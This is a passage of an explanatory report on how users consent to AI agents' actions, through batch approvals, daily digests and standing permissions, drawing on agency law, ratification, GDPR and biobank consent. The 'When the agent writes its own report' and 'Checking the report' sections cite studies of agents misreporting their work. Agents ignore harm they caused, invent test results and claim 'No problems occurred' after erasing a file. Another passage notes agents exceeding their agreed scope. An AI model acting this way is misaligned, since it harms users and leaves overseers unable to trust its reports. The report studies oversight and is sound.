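| The same facts as a linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

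Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The log and the summary contained the same information, so the difference between them measures the effect of organizing it. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the summary may not have reduced harmful approvals any more than the log did.

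It also made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 of these with either version. Hossain and colleagues think one statement may be too compressed for such cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

People decided a little faster with the summary than with the log, but both took roughly twice as long as the short description. The formula for permission requests can help decide when the extra time is worthwhile. In this study, people caught 45% of harmful requests with the short description and about 76% with the summary, an increase of 30.8 percentage points, but the summary took them about 17 seconds longer. Suppose those seconds are worth $0.10. For a $400 purchase with a 2% chance of being unwanted, the summary reduces the expected loss by a further 0.02 × 0.308 × $400, or about $2.46. For filing an email, the further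 reduction is less than two cents.

Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in ordinary use than they did in the study. Half of the study's requests were harmful, and people learn to expect nothing wrong when such requests are rare. But the fuller request would still be worthwhile for the purchase even if it raised the catch rate by only a tenth as much.

Users have time to read fuller requests if there are few of them. At the median times in the study, 13 linked summaries would take about seven minutes, compared with 16 minutes for 60 short descriptions. An assistant that files email and changes the user's private calendar without asking could therefore make fuller requests for its other actions and still take less of the user's time.

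### Sequences in batches and digests

A sequence of actions can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the assistant reads a hospital letter in the morning to block out the date of the user's knee operation, and adds "knee surgery, back on the 20th" to the user's project notes. In the afternoon, a colleague asks for the project schedule, and the assistant sends the notes, which disclose the surgery.

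If standing rules allow the assistant to read letters, edit the user's own documents and write to a particular colleague, the assistant never asks the user for approval. The rules cover each action separately, and none requires health information to stay private.

Batch review could reveal the problem if the message were held back and all three steps were shown together. But the steps may be in different batches, since the assistant read the letter before lunch and wrote the message afterwards. The afternoon list therefore has to include the relevant history, with a line such as "The attached notes include information from a hospital letter".

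A digest covers the whole day, so it could show that information from one private letter reached one colleague, which no single request would have shown. But a digest that gives only totals, such as "14 files read, 3 documents edited, 5 messages sent", would hide the sequence. Even a good digest would arrive after the colleague had read the notes, too late to undo the disclosure. The user could still add a rule about health information to prevent the same thing from happening the following week.

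### When the agent writes its own report

An agent that writes its own digest is reporting on its own performance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how training could make this conflict of interest worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts fluent summaries rewards the model for writing them. Training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure the effect.

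Agents often fail to acknowledge harm they have caused. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined cases of harm and demonstrated attacks in which the agent's reaction was known. In 68% of them, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it lied, for example by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

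A daily digest written by these agents would probably have omitted or misstated the harm in about four out of five cases. The percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because people tend to publish striking failures. But they suggest that making agents more truthful would solve only part of the problem, since an agent can't report a loss it hasn't noticed.

A detailed log can still be wrong if it relies on the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a person who asked an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. The software should record both what the agent attempted and the result, such as the contents of the cart.

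### Checking the report and its reader

Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs to find where its account differs from what it did. For the assistant with 60 actions, ordinary software could do much of this. It could check that the groups in the digest add up to 60, that every failed action appears as a failure, and that each payment, message and deletion has its own line.

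The wording is harder to check because ordinary software can't determine whether "tidied" is a fair description. A safer design would let the agent describe the filing in its own words but report serious actions with a fixed template filled in from the record. The deletion would then always appear as "Permanently deleted: contract_final.pdf", though the template still couldn't show that the file was the only signed copy.

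Another proposal is to plant known problems. A developer can test the agent by giving it an impossible task, such as summarizing a deleted file, and seeing whether it admits that it couldn't do so. The software can also test the person reviewing the agent's output by inserting an error into it. If the reviewer misses the error, their employer could have them take a break, switch tasks or retrain.

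Mitchell and colleagues suggest these measures for workplaces but don't test them. They warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance. With a personal assistant, a planted error also puts a false line in a report that is supposed to be honest, so the user should agree to such tests beforehand. As with planted targets in visual search, the tests might help mainly with mistakes that resemble the planted ones.

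### Clearer reports can raise false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how to present an agent's work. In the first, people used Magentic-UI to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

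The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

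Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. This estimate is uncertain because the study had so few participants, but it is worrying for anyone who judges a digest by how easy it is to read.

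Hossain and colleagues found the opposite in their study, where people's confidence matched their accuracy best with the linked summary. This may be because those summaries were always correct and came from a separate record. A clear but wrong summary could produce more false confidence than a messy log, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether reviewers catch such errors.

People may also need some sign of trouble before they look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed its checks, or passed them despite a hidden defect. They readily recognized faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

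A digest made up entirely of green ticks doesn't warn its reader about uncertainty, so it should show where the agent guessed or couldn't check something, as in "Accepted Sunday lunch; assumed you were free because the family calendar wouldn't open". Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes, and 60 trivial ones could hide an important one.

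### Developers' rules for their models

Separate software can record what an agent does, but the model usually chooses when to ask and what to mention. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, told them to agree with the user on a scope covering which parts of the task they could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when they had to pause. The models had to stay within that scope even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest.

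In one example, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London. The model replies with a list to confirm, including the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. This is close to an honest batch because the user can see the limits and correct any line, even though one yes covers several purchases.

The same document warned against asking about trivial actions, which could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". For actions that are hard to reverse, it recommended backups, trial runs, and a record of what the model did and how to undo it. If a user asked the model to delete six months of promotional emails, the recommended reply offered to archive them instead and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. One question can cover hundreds of emails, and archiving them keeps a mistake reversible, though some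 users would find this unnecessary because they had already said "delete".

OpenAI has revised the document since then, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the two similar overall, but several changes affect consent:

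- Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and disclosing side effects. Previously they couldn't, and Mowshowitz regrets the change.
- Models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that may not delete a file shouldn't ask another agent to do it.
- Models can point out that a user may later regret a choice, but they shouldn't treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.
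- Models should make their actions easy to follow and flag signs that human oversight isn't working.

Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, models should also be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would rule out a digest that presents a guess as a fact.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. A specific rule, such as showing a list before unsubscribing, is easier to check against a log than good character. But a model also needs judgment in situations the rules don't cover, such as the hospital letter.

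A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If a user needs the assistant to ask before every permanent deletion, the software around the model still has to enforce that.

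## Whether early permission or late notice counts as consent

A sceptic can argue that neither a standing rule nor a daily digest counts as consent, even if the software enforces the rule perfectly and every line of the digest is accurate.

Suppose a user sets a rule on Monday that lets the assistant delete old files. On Friday it deletes a folder from 2009 that holds the only scans of some family letters. The user was thinking of forgotten downloads when they agreed. Since people consent to an act under a certain description, the sceptic would say that the user agreed only to the phrase "old files" and was not asked about the letters. A digest is worse on this view, because the user learns of the action when it is too late to refuse, and if they stay silent, the software carries on as though they had approved.

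People often give each other permission in advance. Someone going on holiday may leave a neighbour a key and ask them to take in any parcels. The neighbour doesn't phone about each one, and most people would say the owner has consented to the neighbour taking in all of them, even one the owner had forgotten ordering. But the owner hasn't consented to the neighbour opening the parcels or lending the key to a cousin. An open-ended permission can be real consent if both sides understand roughly what it is for. Lawyers have long worked on where such permissions end.

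### Authority given in advance

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the action.

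That test applies at the moment of the action, so permission given on Monday may not cover what the agent does on Friday. Authority also ends once the agent should realize that the principal would no longer agree. If a manager tells an employee to reorder ink every month and then sells the printer, the employee should stop without waiting for new instructions. A standing rule in software would keep ordering ink unless someone had given it an end date or a way to detect the change.

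DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal can give an agent general permission without approving each deal. But if the agent has a personal interest in a deal, the principal must consent to at least that type of deal, and the agent must disclose the facts that matter. By analogy, a rule allowing purchases up to $50 would cover ordinary shopping, but not purchases that earn the assistant's maker a commission, unless the user knew about the commission and allowed that kind of purchase.

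Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009) sets similar limits. An agent may do whatever is necessary, proper and usual for the job, but general authority, however broad, doesn't let the agent define the scope of its own authority or override specific instructions. An assistant told to "handle my email, but don't write to clients" couldn't rely on its general authority over email to write to them.

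The code lets an agent disobey instructions when disobeying is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to ask. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models were stricter about staying within the agreed scope. The stricter approach is probably better for software, given how often agents overstepped in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

With a few exceptions, a principal can withdraw authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The old Claude Cowork sessions that kept their access to a folder would fail a similar test.

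### Where the analogy breaks down

These rules apply to people and organizations. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. Agency law therefore doesn't determine what an AI assistant may do, and comparing a category rule to a principal's authority is only an analogy.

When a user's software makes a purchase, the law may still bind the user, even one who never agreed to it in any ordinary sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract without any person reviewing the terms.

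A human agent also shares much of the principal's background knowledge, has a reputation to protect and may be liable for exceeding their authority. An AI assistant has little of this, so its standing rules should be narrower than the instructions someone would give a trusted employee.

### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been allowed to do it.

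Ratification matters only for actions in a digest that went beyond the assistant's rules. If a standing rule already allowed the assistant to file 40 emails, the user has nothing to ratify, and the digest just reports the work.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with complete knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval must identify the conduct it covers, and that open-ended approval is ineffective. An "Approve all" button under a list of 47 actions would therefore be a poor way to ratify the one that exceeded the agent's authority.

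Courts have applied these requirements to people who seemed to approve. In *Dean v. Bassett*, a California case from 1881, the court held that approval doesn't bind a principal who misunderstood what the agent had done. DeMott describes a more recent case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court found that his actions didn't clearly ratify it. Similarly, a user who accepts a refund for an unwanted purchase hasn't approved the purchase.

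Suppose a user asks for a shortlist of hotels and the assistant books one. The next digest reports the booking:

| What the user does | If a human assistant had booked the room | By analogy, for software |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an accurate report and chooses "keep" | The user has probably ratified the booking | The user has accepted this booking, but not future ones |
| Chooses "keep" after a report that left out a $90 cancellation fee | The user can probably take back the approval, having lacked a material fact | The acceptance doesn't count |
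| Reads the report and does nothing | Usually no ratification, though past dealings can change that | The booking is still undecided |
| Never opens the report | Usually no ratification | The user hasn't accepted anything |

Keeping a benefit can also amount to ratification. In California, this requires notice of the act (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). But ignoring reports isn't always a defence, because American courts can find that a principal ratified an act by choosing not to look into it, for example by keeping the proceeds despite clear signs of trouble. DeMott points out that third parties are almost always the ones who rely on ratification in the United States. A finding of ratification may settle who has to pay without showing that the principal actually agreed.

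Someone may also accept an act only because refusing it would leave them worse off. In DeMott's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without permission, and the borrower goes bankrupt. If the principal files a claim to recover the money, the agent is still liable. A user who keeps an unwanted train ticket because it is non-refundable is in a similar position, so software that learns from past choices shouldn't count keeping the ticket as approval.

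### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has detailed rules on consent to the processing of personal data. It does not govern whether one person or program may act for another, and it allows an organization to process data without consent if it has another legal basis, such as a contract. The consent rules are still useful here because they deal with the same problems of silence, bundling and withdrawal.

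The Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR bans pre-ticked boxes* (2018) explains that Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 32, an explanatory passage reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent. By that standard, an unread digest does not count as consent, and neither does a batch in which every item starts out approved.

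But Recital 32 doesn't require a separate yes for every operation. One consent can cover everything an organization does for the same purpose, and electronic requests for consent shouldn't disrupt the service unnecessarily. This supports standing rules, but suggests organizing them by purpose as well as consequence. For example, "send messages to arrange my trip" is a better candidate for a single permission than "send messages".

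Under Recital 43, the law presumes that consent isn't free if a person can give only a single bundled consent when separate ones would be appropriate. Recital 42 adds that people need a genuine choice and must be able to refuse without suffering for it. An assistant that files email only for users who also let it read their bank statements would fail both tests, unless it needed the statements to file the email.

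Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and ISW Legal's *Article 7 Conditions for consent* notes that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a user can allow a whole category with one tap, a "never" setting four menus deep would not meet this standard. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising parts of the GDPR so that websites would have to obey privacy choices a person sets once in their browser, much like a standing rule. EU governments removed this from their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. They kept a requirement that a website wait four months before repeating a refused request for the same purpose. An AI assistant could similarly wait before again proposing a purchase its user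 has refused.

None of this is law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The governments' text would also confirm that companies can rely on a "legitimate interest" to develop and operate AI systems without asking for consent, although people could object. The final rules might therefore make consent less important for the data an agent handles.

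*Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts for its user by mistake or because of an attack. An assistant allowed to browse, for instance, might click "accept all" to read a news page and so give strangers permission to track the user. The authority says agents shouldn't give consent automatically without some kind of control. It also advises organizations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible.

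Britain's regulator, the ICO, warns that organizations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report isn't formal guidance, but the warning applies equally well to a rule such as "manage my life admin".

### Consent for stored samples

Medical researchers have a version of the same problem. A biobank stores blood or tissue for decades, and donors can't know what scientists will want to study in 2045. Biobanks have developed three main responses:

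- With broad consent, the donor agrees once to future research within stated limits, and an ethics committee usually reviews each new study.
- With tiered consent, the donor chooses among categories, such as allowing cancer research but refusing commercial use.
- With dynamic consent, the donor uses a website or app to follow the research, answer new requests and change earlier choices.

Broad and tiered consent resemble standing rules of different widths. Dynamic consent adds reports and new requests.

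Many people seem comfortable with broad consent. Simon, L'Heureux and colleagues surveyed 751 people in Iowa for *Active choice but not too active* (2011). About two-thirds wanted a biobank to get their agreement before including them, but broad consent was more popular than choosing categories or approving each study. For *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (2017), Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues randomly assigned 13,000 American patients to read about a biobank with broad or tiered consent. About 66% said they would take part, and the kind of consent made no clear difference. But only 16% of the people invited completed the survey, and the biobank was hypothetical.

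People who had already given samples were less accepting of late notice. In *Glad You Asked* (2010), Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues reported that 86% of 1,340 study participants agreed when researchers asked for new permission to put their data in a federal database. Of 365 who agreed and then answered a survey, 90% said it was important that the researchers had asked. Two-thirds thought it would have been unacceptable just to notify them, and 40% said the same of letting them opt out. So even people who would have said yes may object to being told in a digest instead of being asked. The survey left out those who refused, who might have objected more strongly.

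Dynamic consent gives people more say but also more work. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, argue that it shifts ethical review from committees to individual donors. They prefer broad consent with competent ethical review and regular information for donors. A donor who gets a request for every project could be in the same position as the user with 60 permission requests, although a biobank would rarely ask that often.

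A donor can reasonably agree to unknown research because a committee of people outside the project will review it first. Personal agents have no such committee. An automated reviewer checks each new action, but the company that sells the agent usually builds the reviewer and chooses its rules.

### Too much work for one person's consent

The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that better consent requests are enough to protect privacy. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that even a well-informed, rational person couldn't manage their privacy by consenting to each use of their data. Too many organizations hold it, and harm often comes from combining facts that seemed harmless when the person disclosed them. The benefit of agreeing is also immediate, while the harm may appear years later.

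The same reasoning applies to standing rules. A user who sets them one at a time may not foresee how they combine, as in the earlier example of the knee operation.

Solove wants to keep consent, because making every choice for people would be paternalistic. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he suggests treating most consent in privacy law as something between a yes and a no. Such consent would give an organization limited permission, along with duties to be loyal, respect reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. Under this approach, a broad rule about email could justify filing messages, but the assistant's maker would still be responsible for preventing a careless permanent deletion.

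His argument has limits here because he was writing about companies that collect data for their own ends, whereas an assistant is supposed to serve its user. A company could also misuse it by claiming that consent is hopeless and then making all the decisions itself, so duties help only if someone outside the company can enforce them.

### People who never agreed

Even perfect consent from the user doesn't cover the people who receive the assistant's messages. People don't normally ask permission before sending an email, so the assistant doesn't need recipients' consent to every message. But recipients can reasonably expect the assistant not to mislead them or make them deal with the consequences of the user's indecision.

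Suppose an assistant agrees, without authority, to buy a bicycle for $300. By the time the user reads about it that evening, they have seen a similar one for $250. DeMott compares the power to ratify a deal to an option, because the principal can wait and accept only if the deal still looks attractive. Meanwhile, the seller may have turned away another buyer. A daily digest could leave the seller waiting for more than a day.

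Legal systems differ in how they protect the other party to a deal. In the United States, the seller can withdraw before the principal ratifies the deal, but in England they can't. In Germany, the seller can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. California's code also prevents ratification from harming third parties retroactively without their consent. An assistant could avoid much of the problem by telling the seller that the user must still confirm the offer, and by when.

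Other people's privacy is harder to protect because a mailbox contains their secrets too, as the AEPD's guidance points out for agents inside organizations. If a friend writes about her divorce, the user may let an assistant read the email, but the friend hasn't agreed to share that news with an AI company. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal reasons, but it does apply to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for them. The user can at least exclude some conversations or stop the assistant from repeating what it reads there.

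### When each pattern passes the test

Each of the three patterns can produce honest consent from the user under these conditions:

| Condition | Batch review | Daily digest | Permission by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description | The list shows each action and its side effects, and the software runs exactly what the user saw | The user knew beforehand what the agent would do without asking, and the report comes from the software's own record | The rule names the consequence and gives examples, including a serious one |
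| Clear scope | The yes covers only the listed actions and lapses if important facts change | "Keep" covers one item and doesn't permit similar ones later | The rule states its purpose, limits and end date |
| Partial refusal | The user answers item by item, and no item starts out approved | The user can exclude kinds of action beforehand and undo single items afterwards | The user can decide each category separately and still use the rest of the service |
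| Attention | Lists are short, and serious actions stand apart | The user actively chose the arrangement and reads reports while undo still works; if they stop reading, the agent does less | The user makes an active choice, preferably about a real case, and sees later what the rule has allowed |
| Withdrawal | The user can cancel an approved action until it runs | The user can easily make the agent ask first again | A change takes effect at once in every session and for every helper agent |

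With a daily digest, consent comes from the user's earlier choice to let the agent act first. If the agent acts outside that choice, a good report lets the user accept or reverse the action, but the agent still acted without consent. The agent can delete something permanently and report it in the digest only if the user had already clearly allowed that kind of deletion.
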